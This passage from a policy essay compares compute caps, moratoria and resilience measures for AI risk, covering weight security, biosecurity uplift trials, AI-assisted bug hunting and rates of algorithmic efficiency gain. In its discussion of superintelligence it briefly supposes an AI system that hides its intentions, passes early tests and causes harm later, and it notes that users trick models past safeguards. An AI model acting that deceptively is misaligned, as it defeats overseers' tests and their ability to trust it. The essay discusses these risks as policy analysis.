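The export ban puts similar pressure on other governments, which could buy American hardware again once they passed comparable laws. This might work on countries that depend on Nvidia. China has less to lose, since the United States already denies it the most advanced chips. The bill also quotes Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic in favor of slowing down. Both supported this only if other countries did the same, whereas the bill would have the United States stop first.

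Brookings, a Washington research institution, argues that moratoria cannot replace oversight. It says demand for computing power continues during a pause, so officials have to use the time to collect data, make companies disclose more, protect electricity customers and negotiate with residents. Its main concern is data centers' effects on their neighbors, but the objection is at least as strong for catastrophic risk, because a county can write zoning rules within a year, whereas approving AI products as safe would require reliable tests for dangerous abilities and enough people to run them, which even the EU's AI Office may lack.

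The moratorium bill would do little to prepare for that work. It would have the Energy Department publish quarterly reports on each AI data center's finances, water, energy, emissions, noise and wages, but the U.S. Senate text would not require owners to report how many chips a site holds or which models are trained there. Sanders and Casar's proposed Department of AI would be better placed to request that information.

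## The case for intervening elsewhere: models, uses and defenses

Treaties, compute thresholds and moratoria all apply to the training of AI models or to the data centers where it happens. Many critics who take the dangers of AI seriously think governments should instead protect finished models from theft, regulate the companies that make them and the people who use them, and strengthen likely targets of attack.

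### The wrong-target argument

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, made a widely discussed version of this argument in April 2025 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. It has four premises:

1. Many organizations know how to build capable models.
2. Anyone who obtains a model's weights can copy them.
3. Better methods and cheaper hardware keep reducing the cost of reaching a given ability.
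4. An attacker needs a capable model, which takes far less hardware to run than to train.

If all four hold, limits on large facilities can delay the spread of a dangerous ability but cannot contain it.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue against what they call nonproliferation, meaning any policy that limits how many people or countries can obtain powerful AI. Their examples include chip export controls, licenses for developers and bans on open-weight models. They point out that many organizations publish their complete code, data and training methods, and that a government or a rich company can easily afford to train a leading model. They also write that "algorithmic improvements and reductions to hardware costs continually lower the barrier to entry." As training gets cheaper, watching data centers becomes less practical, and governments would need ever harsher measures to keep limiting access.

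The two restated their case in 2026 in the institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They write that controls on nuclear weapons took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force, but that governments could enforce them because the weapons depend on enriched uranium, which is hard to get. They see no equivalent for AI. Their argument understates how hard advanced chips are to make, since a single company supplies the machines that print the finest circuits. Still, a trained model can be copied without further training, unlike a bomb, which needs its own uranium.

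The argument works best against limits that let frontier training continue somewhere, such as a local moratorium or a reporting rule. It is weaker against a worldwide cap, because no one can steal, leak or distill a model that was never trained. If the cap held, the remaining danger would be that someone reached the same ability with a permitted amount of compute. The argument's first premise is also only partly true, since leading developers keep some of their methods secret.

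Kapoor and Narayanan ask people who favor such restrictions to say where they would stop. They recall that after the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute bomb-making instructions online. The version that passed covered only people who knowingly aided a crime. The draft treaty answers their question by naming four kinds of research it would restrict, but that answer is unlikely to reassure people who worry about state control of science.

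Nonproliferation could also create dangers. If many services depended on a few approved models, one flaw could expose all of them, much as flaws in Microsoft Windows let computer worms spread in the 2000s. Only researchers inside a few companies would have enough access to study the models' safety. A government that relied on keeping AI scarce would be badly prepared if someone leaked a model's weights or found a much cheaper way to train one.

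### Resilience as the alternative

Kapoor and Narayanan would prioritize resilience, by which they mean a system's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which announced a new research organization in November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call resilience "the most neglected component today" of the defenses against AI risk. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want defenses that work even when an attacker has such a model.

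Some of these measures would be useful whatever AI turns out to be. Narayanan and Kapoor list early warning systems, legal protection for researchers and whistleblowers, mandatory reports of AI incidents and more technical expertise in government. They also want defenders to have powerful AI, partly through open-weight models. They acknowledge that this could make a superintelligence harder to control, so they would proceed cautiously and be ready to change course.

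Governments have done little of this so far. Kapoor and Narayanan blame slow policymaking in Washington and the number of people resilience depends on. Congress has to provide money, agencies have to cooperate, and schools, hospitals and power companies have to improve their own defenses, whereas a president can restrict a few AI companies by order. A lack of political will therefore holds back resilience, as it does the treaty. But partial progress on resilience is worth more than partial progress on the treaty, because a hospital can secure its computers without waiting for an agreement with China.

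### Protecting weights and secrets

If copying defeats limits on facilities, an obvious response is to prevent the first unauthorized copy. A developer can encrypt stored weights, give very few employees access to them, and limit how fast data can leave the machines that hold them. Sending a terabyte of weights takes a little over two hours at one gigabit per second, but about three months at one megabit per second, which leaves time to notice the theft. A company with many users cannot limit its whole service this strictly, because a billion answers of a few kilobytes each add up to several terabytes.

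Good security helps prevent the theft of existing models, which limits on new training do not address. It also makes a training cap more useful, because dangerous models built before the cap could still be stolen.

Training methods can be worth stealing, as well as model weights. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) give the example of a foreign government that steals an important training method and builds powerful models of its own. An employee can memorize such a method, so a limit on data transfers would not help. Ball and Ramakrishnan also worry about insiders who sabotage a developer's safety systems without stealing anything.

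Better security cannot undo the release of an open-weight model, and it does not stop a paying customer from distilling a closed one. It is most useful for preventing the theft of a closed model whose abilities nobody else has matched yet, so it becomes less useful as other developers catch up.

### Controlling access to hosted models

A company that runs a model on its own computers and sells access to it can check who its customers are, refuse dangerous requests and close accounts. Many companies also use safety classifiers, separate programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous material. Unlike a shortage of chips, these controls can block a criminal's access to a model without cutting off a hospital's.

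The decision is harder in computer security, because a defender looking for a flaw may make the same request as an attacker. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave companies and open-source groups access to its Mythos model to find flaws in critical software, according to KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026). In October the company merged Glasswing with another program into three levels of access, as Todd reported in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*. Vetted security teams can now use models with weaker safeguards, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). The aim is to give defenders a head start over everyone else.

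Users can sometimes trick a model into ignoring its safeguards, and a criminal might steal a vetted team's account. A company could judge its customers' intentions better if it knew more about them, such as their web searches, but they would lose privacy. Narayanan and Kapoor dislike this kind of central control and consider it another form of nonproliferation.

Open-weight models present a bigger problem, because people who run them on their own hardware can remove the safeguards. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricted access may help in the short run, but they think open models are only months behind the best closed ones. If so, access checks also provide only months of delay. The wrong-target argument therefore counts against access checks for much the same reason it counts against limits on data centers, although checking customers' identities is much cheaper and less disruptive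 than stopping construction.

### Rules for users and for developers

A government can also regulate particular uses of AI. This approach targets harm directly, and some harmful uses, such as identity fraud, are already illegal. But Ball and Ramakrishnan show that such rules can apply very broadly. Until March 2025, Texas legislators considered a bill that would have required companies to write risk plans and impact assessments for AI that affected important decisions, including hiring. They read the bill to mean that a business that posted a job advertisement on social media might have had to assess the site's algorithm, because the algorithm would influence who saw the job.

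Rules on use also come too late for some of the risks that worry supporters of compute limits. If a model learns to deceive people during training, its users generally will not be able to detect this and may be the first people harmed.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead regulate large AI developers as organizations. Their sample text covers any company that spends more than $1 billion in a year on research and development of advanced general-purpose AI. The figure is only an illustration, but it would leave out startups, and regulators would have to update it less often than a compute threshold. OpenAI's o1-mini, released in September 2024 alongside the larger reasoning model o1, almost certainly took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train but could outperform many frontier models at coding and mathematics. A spending rule would still have covered OpenAI.

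Such a rule could also cover dangers that do not come from any single model. A company might use hundreds of small models together, each below a compute threshold, to do what one large model can. It might run a powerful model only internally, for example to trade on financial markets. It might also fail to vet new employees who could sabotage its systems.

Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks. Regulators can approve a drug as a product because it does not usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory, but they supervise a bank as a whole institution because its products can become risky overnight if its internal processes fail. The comparison suits a company that serves hundreds of millions of people with a model it keeps changing, but it suits open-weight models less well, because supervising the developer does not affect copies that others have already downloaded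 and altered.

A spending trigger would also miss a developer that achieved a dangerous capability cheaply, and an American law could not easily reach a foreign developer. California and New York already consider a company's revenue as well as its compute. But a well-funded laboratory with few sales so far could spend billions and stay below their revenue threshold, so spending is probably the better measure of what a company can build.

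Besides covering the right companies, the rules have to make them do something. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), objects that no US law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate. It reports that each of the three leading developers has abandoned or worked around some of its own safety commitments over the past two years. According to Lawfare, the executive branch is considering a self-regulatory body whose rules would bind all frontier developers. Developers could appeal its decisions to a supervising agency and then to a federal court. Critics fear that the industry would control such a body, or that it would regulate too heavily.

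### Physical barriers to biological weapons

A biological attack takes materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information, and governments can make any of these harder to obtain. Kapoor and Narayanan recommend better screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which laboratories buy custom-made from specialized manufacturers. Before shipping an order, a manufacturer that screens checks the customer and compares the order with the genetic sequences of known dangerous organisms. Screening works the same way whether the customer got advice from a hosted model, a stolen one or a textbook, and whether or not the model was trained in a large data center.

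Screening protects the public only if manufacturers everywhere do it properly. It is also less reliable against new designs because it works by comparing them with known threats. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* warns that AI agents can now do some biological design work themselves, which lets more people use specialized design tools. Kapoor and Narayanan would add other barriers, such as tracking access to dangerous materials and asking trusted experts to look for gaps.

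Researchers can test how much these physical steps hold people back. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks in an equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Everyone could use the internet, and a randomly chosen 77 could also use the leading models of mid-2025 with the safety classifiers turned off. The participants worked without guidance on tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus of a kind common in gene therapy.

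| Share who succeeded | With AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Core sequence, assumed when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Core sequence, forecast beforehand | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Core sequence, actual | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Growing cells, actual | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The forecasts came from a survey of 30 skilled forecasters and 47 specialists in biosecurity and virology, which Parry, Williams and colleagues describe in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The respondents greatly overestimated how many novices would finish, with or without AI. The models often gave participants wrong DNA sequences and recommended wrong materials, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

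People with AI still tended to get further, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers monitored. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks afterward, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. So few people completed the core sequence that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The trial rules out a dramatic benefit from those models, but a modest benefit remains possible.

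Novices improved much more on tasks they could do at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised their accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. According to METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026), written by one of the laboratory trial's organizers, OpenAI's o3 model had already outperformed 94 percent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. The difference between the computer and laboratory results supports Kapoor and Narayanan's view that much of the protection lies outside the model.

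However, the trial tested models that are now well over a year old, a long time in AI. It also tested beginners, and *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that help for experts matters more and will come first. GovAI similarly expects AI agents to let experts test far more designs than before. The trial did not measure how much DNA screening would hinder an attacker, because participants could choose from materials already in the laboratory. A real attacker would have to obtain those materials, which would presumably make success less likely.

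Narayanan and Kapoor argue that defenses against ordinary bioterrorism will also work against bioterrorists who use AI. The same kinds of defense would mostly work, but more would be needed. If AI doubled the number of people able to attempt an attack, and screening stopped the same share of them, twice as many people would get past it.

### Finding and fixing software flaws

AI that helps attackers find weaknesses in software can also help the software's owners find them first. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that security researchers have long used tools that find weaknesses far better than any unaided person can. Fuzzers, for example, feed a program large amounts of unusual input until something breaks. Anyone could download these tools, and they strengthened defense because companies ran them on their own software. Kapoor and Narayanan grant that earlier changes of this kind were painful.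 In the early years of the internet, teenagers could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines.

Project Glasswing is a large test of the same idea. Participants had verified at least 129,000 flaws by October 2026, according to The Hacker News. Anthropic keeps a public record of the flaws that it, rather than other participants, finds in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. The security company VulnCheck analyzed that record in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). The table gives VulnCheck's count and the number of reported flaws from Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026).

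| Anthropic's public record, early November 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| All findings | 37,966 |
| Duplicates | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |
| Reported to maintainers, not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Marked fixed | 217 |

Only about 0.6 percent of all the findings had a recorded fix. The share was about 4 percent among flaws that had reached a maintainer, which is a fairer measure because most apparently had not. Since September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings but recorded only 15 more fixes. Some reports also wasted maintainers' time. VulnCheck found that the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports.

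KIberblick compared these criticisms with Anthropic's own figures and found the criticisms only partly justified. The public record leaves out flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products, and those companies can pay staff to do the work. Newer figures for open-source software are also better. By the end of November, maintainers had patched 629 of 5,087 reported flaws, about 12 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). Better record keeping may partly explain such a sharp rise within a month.

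AI has made finding flaws much faster than fixing them. A patch protects a system only once someone installs it, and Kapoor and Narayanan worry most about schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies, which often lack the staff to do so. Attackers do not seem to have taken much advantage yet. VulnCheck could trace 442 flaws in the public catalog to Anthropic, and it found evidence of attacks using only two of them. But if defenders have only a few months before similar models become widely available, clearing the backlog of several thousand reported flaws would take much of that time.

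Anthropic plans to introduce a 30-day disclosure period in January 2027 for its most serious findings, which is presumably how long maintainers will have before it publishes the details. That would put more pressure on maintainers to act, but it would not give volunteers more time to write fixes. Funding maintainers and giving them AI tools that write and test fixes would probably help more.

### Resilience against a hostile state

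Rival governments could also be attackers, along with criminals and terrorists. RAND's AGI Rideout strategy, by Frelinger and Mueller, addresses what the United States should do about a rival government with advanced AI. It recommends making the country's AI industry harder to disrupt and developing ways to counter new AI-enabled weapons as rivals build them. The strategy aims to avoid a disaster during the race to AGI and leave later leaders with as many choices as possible, rather than to win the race or slow it.

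A country could follow this strategy whether or not its rivals signed or obeyed a treaty. It would also provide some protection against weapons that a rival developed with AI too small for any cap to cover. But it requires the United States to develop countermeasures about as quickly as its rivals develop weapons, which gets harder the faster AI advances.

Mazarr, also of RAND, expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and in some fields long before others, so that neither side gains a sudden, decisive advantage. He proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects. At home, he would protect critical infrastructure, train the population, plan for disaster recovery and prepare essential services to keep working while damaged. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, also wants resilience at the center of national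 AI strategy. Mazarr's plan depends heavily on his forecast, because if AI systems began improving themselves quickly, as supporters of MAIM fear, there might be no time to build the defenses he describes.

### Systems that outmatch their defenders

Most supporters of compute limits have no objection to patching software or screening DNA. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) warns that AI systems skilled at hacking and virology would make it easier for small groups to cause a catastrophe. That is a reason both to prepare for such attacks and to keep advanced chips away from the people who might carry them out. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang disagree with Narayanan and Kapoor about whether preparation is enough.

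The defenses described above mostly deal with abilities that people already understand. Screeners compare DNA with known threats, and programmers repair flaws that someone has found. A system much more intelligent than its defenders could look for methods that nobody had thought to guard against. It might also behave well in tests and cause harm later. Resilience also depends on society surviving the first serious failure and learning from it, and Yudkowsky's central claim is that nobody would survive such a failure with superintelligence.

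Narayanan and Kapoor call this kind of catastrophe speculative, meaning that nobody knows whether the true risk is above zero and that research could help settle the question. They expect organizations to try an AI system on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones, so a dangerously literal or careless system would fail early. A system that deliberately hid its intentions might pass these early trials. They treat deception as an engineering problem and argue that developers can examine a model's internal workings, use other AI systems to detect lies, and rely on further safeguards if one fails.

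*AI is not normal technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor posted on the forum LessWrong, accepts that AI may affect the world gradually at first but denies that this makes it like earlier technologies. A slow start is weak evidence about what a much more capable system could do. The reply still treats some of their policy conclusions as plausible, because a country that slowed work on its defenses while its adversaries improved their weapons would be in danger.

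Narayanan and Kapoor concede that nonproliferation "might help to contain a superintelligence." They reject it because they consider misuse, inequality and concentrated power the greater dangers and think estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe have no sound basis. Someone who shares their doubts about those estimates could still support nonproliferation, since not knowing the size of a risk is no reason to treat it as small.

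The two approaches conflict most clearly over open-weight models, but much of the rest is compatible. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* recommends measures meant to be worthwhile even if AI never automates its own research. These include both resilience and technology for verifying agreements between countries that distrust each other, which a treaty on compute would need. Resilience also makes delay more valuable. A pause of a few months would not contain a dangerous ability that others could soon reproduce, but it would give maintainers and hospitals more time to install fixes before attackers had it.

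## How fast the computing power needed for a given ability falls

Algorithmic progress lets developers reach the same ability with less compute, so it shortens the time that a limit on large training runs can hold back a dangerous ability. The wrong-target argument assumes that this progress is fast, and the draft treaty restricts research because of it. Published estimates of how fast the required compute falls range from threefold to sixtyfold a year. A limit that would work for most of a decade at the slowest of these rates would work for about two years at the fastest.

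### The erosion formula

Researchers compare training methods by their compute-equivalent gain. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) writes this gain as a function f(C). If an old method needs C operations to reach some level of performance, the new one needs C / f(C), so a gain of 3 means the new method needs a third of the compute. A method here includes the network's design, the training procedure and how a developer divides compute between a larger model and more data.

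The simplest assumption is that methods improve at a steady rate and help runs of every size equally. If an ability takes C₀ operations today, and the requirement falls by a factor of r each year, then after t years it takes

C(t) = C₀ / rᵗ.

The table applies this formula to an ability that now takes 10²⁶ FLOP. At the cautious rate used earlier, about 100,000 H100s could train a model with that ability in a month today.

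| Yearly fall (r) | Halving time | Time to fall 10,000-fold | Compute needed after three years | H100s for a one-month run by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 12 months | 13.3 years | 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 12,500 |
| 3 times | 7.6 months | 8.4 years | 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 3,700 |
| 10 times | 3.6 months | 4 years | 10²³ FLOP | 100 |
| 20 times | 2.8 months | 3.1 years | 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | 13 |
| 60 times | 2 months | 2.2 years | 4.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP | Less than 1 |

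A 10,000-fold fall would reduce the requirement to 10²² FLOP. Sixteen H100s, the most the draft treaty would leave unregistered, could do that much computing in 18 days. To keep the ability out of reach, a regulator that reviewed the cap every two years would have to cut it ninefold each time if the requirement fell threefold a year, or 3,600-fold if it fell sixtyfold a year.

### Why the estimates differ

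The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and others of language models from 2012 to 2023. The study covers only pre-training, and its statistical model assumes that all laboratories had equally good methods at any given time, which Ho now calls clearly false. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an Epoch AI newsletter article that gives his personal views, he accepts that progress may have been as much as nine times slower than the study estimated. But his best guess for current progress, including post-training, is tenfold a year.

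Ho doubts that new algorithms explain all of this. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after OpenAI's GPT-2, so at a tenfold yearly rate it would be about a million times more efficient, yet the two designs are fairly similar. He thinks much of the improvement came from data, as developers replaced raw web pages with filtered and machine-written text aimed at the tasks they cared about. A ban on algorithm research would not restrict these gains unless it also covered training data.

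Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models on a single scale of capability by combining their results on 38 tests. They assume that

capability = k × log(compute) + b,

where k is the benefit of extra compute and b is the quality of the methods. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for the same capability falls by a factor of

r = e^(Δb/k).

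The average values, 0.297 for Δb and 0.168 for k, imply that the computing power needed for a given ability falls about sixfold a year. But k could be estimated from only 12 models, all from Meta's Llama series, and a small change in k has a large effect because the exponent is Δb divided by k. The Llama 2 models alone give a fourfold fall a year, and the Llama 3.1 models alone give a twentyfold fall.

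The sixtyfold figure, from Scher (2025), *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, instead measures how quickly the compute needed to reproduce an ability falls after a model first reaches it. For each of a series of scores on a general index, Scher recorded the least compute that any model had needed so far and fitted a line to its decline from 2023 to 2025. The median decline was sixteenfold a year, and an average weighted by his own judgment was about sixtyfold. Rates for individual scores ranged from twofold to almost 30,000-fold, which led one commenter to call the method unreliable. Scher's overall estimate is about twentyfold a year.

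| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly fall | Stated range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and others, 2024 | Pre-training, 2012 to 2023 | 3 times | 1.5 to 64 times, after a later update |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Mostly pre-training, without distilled models | 6 times | 1 to 50 times |
| Scher, 2025 | Catching up with earlier models, 2023 to 2025 | 20 times overall | 2 to 200 times |
| Ho's guess in the Epoch AI article, 2026 | All training | 10 times | 2 to 50 times |

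Catching up is easier than going first because followers know that the goal is achievable and can use distillation. Developers may also tailor newer models to the tests. Some of the apparent savings come from shifting compute from training to inference. Scher compares two models that the Chinese company Alibaba released seven and a half months apart. The newer one took about a tenth of the compute to train and scored higher, but it cost more to run because it wrote out much longer reasoning.

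A single dataset can produce nearly the whole range of estimates. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analyzed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Improvements shared across the field cut the compute needed for a given score 7.5-fold between early 2023 and late 2024, or three- to fourfold a year. But the least compute any major developer used to reach a modest score fell 50-fold in about two years, or roughly sixfold a year. With small developers included, it fell almost 8,000-fold, or close to sixtyfold a year.

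Containing an existing ability depends on the least computing power that any successful training run needs, because one capable group is enough to reproduce it. The catch-up rate is therefore the relevant one for a local moratorium or a reporting rule. It probably overstates how fast a worldwide cap would weaken, since nobody could copy a stronger model that the cap had prevented. New abilities have also depended heavily on scale. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 percent of performance differences at the frontier to training compute.

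There is also some evidence of slow progress at a fixed budget. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) fitted curves for the best score developers could expect from a given amount of pre-training. On four of six tests, the curves for earlier models also described later ones well. The attainable score kept rising steadily only in mathematics.

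### Gains that depend on scale

Each of these estimates applies a single rate to both small and large runs. Gundlach and colleagues tested that assumption by trying to find the sources of the historical gain, which the 2024 work put at 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. They replaced components of a small modern transformer with older alternatives, one at a time, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same error. Most components made less than a twofold difference.

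Together, the changes Gundlach and colleagues tested cut the computing power needed 7.9-fold compared with an LSTM, the network design common before the transformer. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7-fold, so the improvements partly overlap. The researchers then added estimates from other research for mixtures of experts, better data and better ways of splitting text into tokens. That brought the total to about 76-fold, far short of 22,000-fold.

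They next trained LSTMs, early-style transformers and modern transformers at a range of sizes. Both kinds of transformer improved with compute at nearly the same rate. The LSTMs improved more slowly, so they needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern transformer at one error level and 29 times as much at a lower one. When Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to about 10²² FLOP, their figure for typical notable models in 2023, they could account for a 3,360-fold gain:

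- 352-fold from replacing LSTMs with early transformers
- 3.7-fold from a 2022 correction to the rule for dividing compute between model size and data
- 2.6-fold from everything else

On a logarithmic scale, the transformer and the 2022 correction make up 88 percent of the 3,360-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues can explain. They would make up about 72 percent of the original 22,000-fold estimate, which is 6.5 times as large.

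A method's advantage grows with scale if it makes error fall faster as compute rises. Suppose avoidable error is proportional to C⁻ᵃ with an old method and C⁻ᵇ with a new one, where b is larger than a. Then the compute-equivalent gain is proportional to C^(1 − a/b).

As an invented example, if a/b is 0.75 and the new method gives no benefit at 10²² FLOP, it gives a tenfold benefit at 10²⁶ FLOP. The large developer's requirement falls from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP, while someone limited to 10²² FLOP gains nothing. More improvements of the same kind would bring the large developer's requirement closer to 10²² FLOP without reaching it. Under the erosion formula, the requirement would eventually fall below any limit.

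The evidence for this pattern comes from experiments on very small models. The largest transformer had 29 million parameters and the largest LSTM about 20 million, whereas large models have hundreds of billions. Ho objected that an earlier version of the work extended the curves across five orders of magnitude. Over that range, an error of 0.1 in the exponent of the gain would change the result more than threefold. Better-tuned LSTMs might also have narrowed the gap with transformers. But when Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the slopes by 25 percent, the transformer and the 2022 correction still explained most of the gain they reconstructed.

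*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) supports part of the finding. It reports that methods meant to work at any scale gave small models a combined gain of up to 3.5-fold, while methods meant for large models made small ones worse. However, *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) attributes most efficiency gains to many small improvements and few to breakthroughs like the transformer. Ho also points out that AI improved over the year before his article without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale does.

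Gundlach and colleagues show that the measured rate of efficiency gains depends on which architecture is the baseline. A series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers appears to become 63 percent more efficient each year when compared with LSTMs, but has a constant twofold advantage over ordinary transformers, which means no yearly progress. A high historical rate therefore does not guarantee that anyone will soon reproduce today's models with less computing power.

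For small runs, r may be much lower than the usual estimates. A 76-fold gain over 11 years is about 1.5-fold a year, and at that rate the computing power needed would take 23 years to fall 10,000-fold. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues think the whole gain could be as little as 20-fold, which is less than the gain they attribute to ten years of better hardware.

The low rate applies to experiments with tiny models, so it offers little reassurance about a determined group with a small cluster. A single H100 does 10¹⁶ FLOP in under half a minute, and 16 of them can do about 10²² FLOP in a few weeks. At that scale, the reconstructed gain is 3,360-fold.

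*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that a long-term cap on compute could also lead researchers to develop algorithms that make better use of small training runs. Past methods may favor large runs partly because developers expected to keep getting more chips.

### Wider access and a moving frontier

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 but $5 in 2021, because methods improved and hardware got cheaper. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing power a dollar buys grows about 1.5-fold a year. Combined with threefold algorithmic progress a year, this would cut the cost of training a model with a given ability 10,000-fold in about six years.

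Pilz and colleagues describe two consequences of this fall in the computing power needed. The access effect is that more people can afford to train a model with a given ability. The performance effect is that a given budget buys more ability, so the richest developers can train more capable models while others match their earlier ones. A dangerous general ability should therefore appear first at a large developer, then at smaller companies, and eventually among individuals. Specialized models can be an exception, because some need little computing power. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, according to Pilz and colleagues.

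Pilz and colleagues conclude that overseeing the largest developers can address the most severe risks, at least for a time. They suggest using the leading models for defense in the meantime.

A lead is less useful in biology, where attacking may be easier than defending. Diminishing returns could also shrink the lead. Research summarized by the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy (2026) predicts that models trained with modest resources will approach the best ones over time. However, Mertens and colleagues found that scale still explained most of the best models' advantage.

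A strict cap would weaken the performance effect further by stopping law-abiding developers from training with more computing power. At the faster rate used for the draft treaty, a hidden cluster of 100 H100s could match the largest legal training run in four months. Defenders would still have models trained before the cap, but those would gradually lose their advantage as methods improved.

### Whether caps would slow research

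Researchers need compute to test new methods, so a cap might also slow algorithmic progress. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines how many past discoveries a cap would have blocked. It lists 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimates the compute used in the original papers' experiments. The table gives six of these examples, with the hardware converted at Barnett's rate of about 1,000 trillion operations a second per H100.

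| Innovation | Purpose | FLOP used in experiments | Hardware, in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding | Splits text into tokens | 9 × 10¹⁸ | 0.02 |
| Transformer | Basic network design | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 0.09 |
| AdamW | Adjusts weights during training | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | Not given |
| RMSNorm | Keeps training stable | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 0.15 |
| ZeRO | Spreads training over many chips | Negligible | 50 |
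| FlashAttention | Speeds up part of the transformer | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 2.5 |

A cap of 10²¹ FLOP would have allowed all six techniques. A cap of 10²⁰ would have blocked RMSNorm and FlashAttention, and a cap of 10¹⁹ would have blocked everything except byte-pair encoding and ZeRO. A hardware limit of eight H100s, however, would have blocked ZeRO, because it needs many chips but little computation.

Barnett found that either a cap at the compute used to train GPT-2, a model from 2019, or a limit of eight H100s would have blocked only about half of the 36 innovations. He concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. The draft treaty would not require clusters of 16 H100s to be registered, so researchers could have made at least half of these discoveries on unregistered hardware.

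Caps on computing power may matter more in future. Among innovations that needed substantial computation, the FLOP used grew about 2.5-fold a year, and the hardware required about doubled each year. If those trends continue, a typical innovation in 2028 will take 10²⁴ FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. The draft treaty would then require researchers to do such work in monitored data centers.

Barnett's count leaves out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale, so it understates how much compute the research used. But researchers with less compute would probably run smaller experiments and abandon bad ideas sooner. He also excluded post-training and the secret methods of the leading companies.

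Counting innovations also gives them equal weight. The transformer accounts for most of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues reconstruct, and its original experiments could be repeated on a single H100 in little more than a day. A cap on compute would not have prevented the transformer's invention, but it could have kept researchers from seeing much of its value, because its advantage over the LSTM grows with scale. Gundlach and colleagues therefore think limits on compute could slow algorithmic progress substantially, which is more encouraging for supporters of caps than Barnett's conclusion.

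### AI systems as researchers

The erosion formula assumes a constant rate, but AI systems that do AI research could raise it. If the computing power needed fell by a factor of three in the first year and that factor doubled every year, a 10,000-fold fall would take just over four years instead of 8.4. AI is already helping developers write software. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, the share of working days on which contributors to OpenAI's Codex project completed code that required very high effort rose from about 2 to 8 percent in the year to mid-2026. But faster programming does not by itself show that developers are finding better training methods faster.

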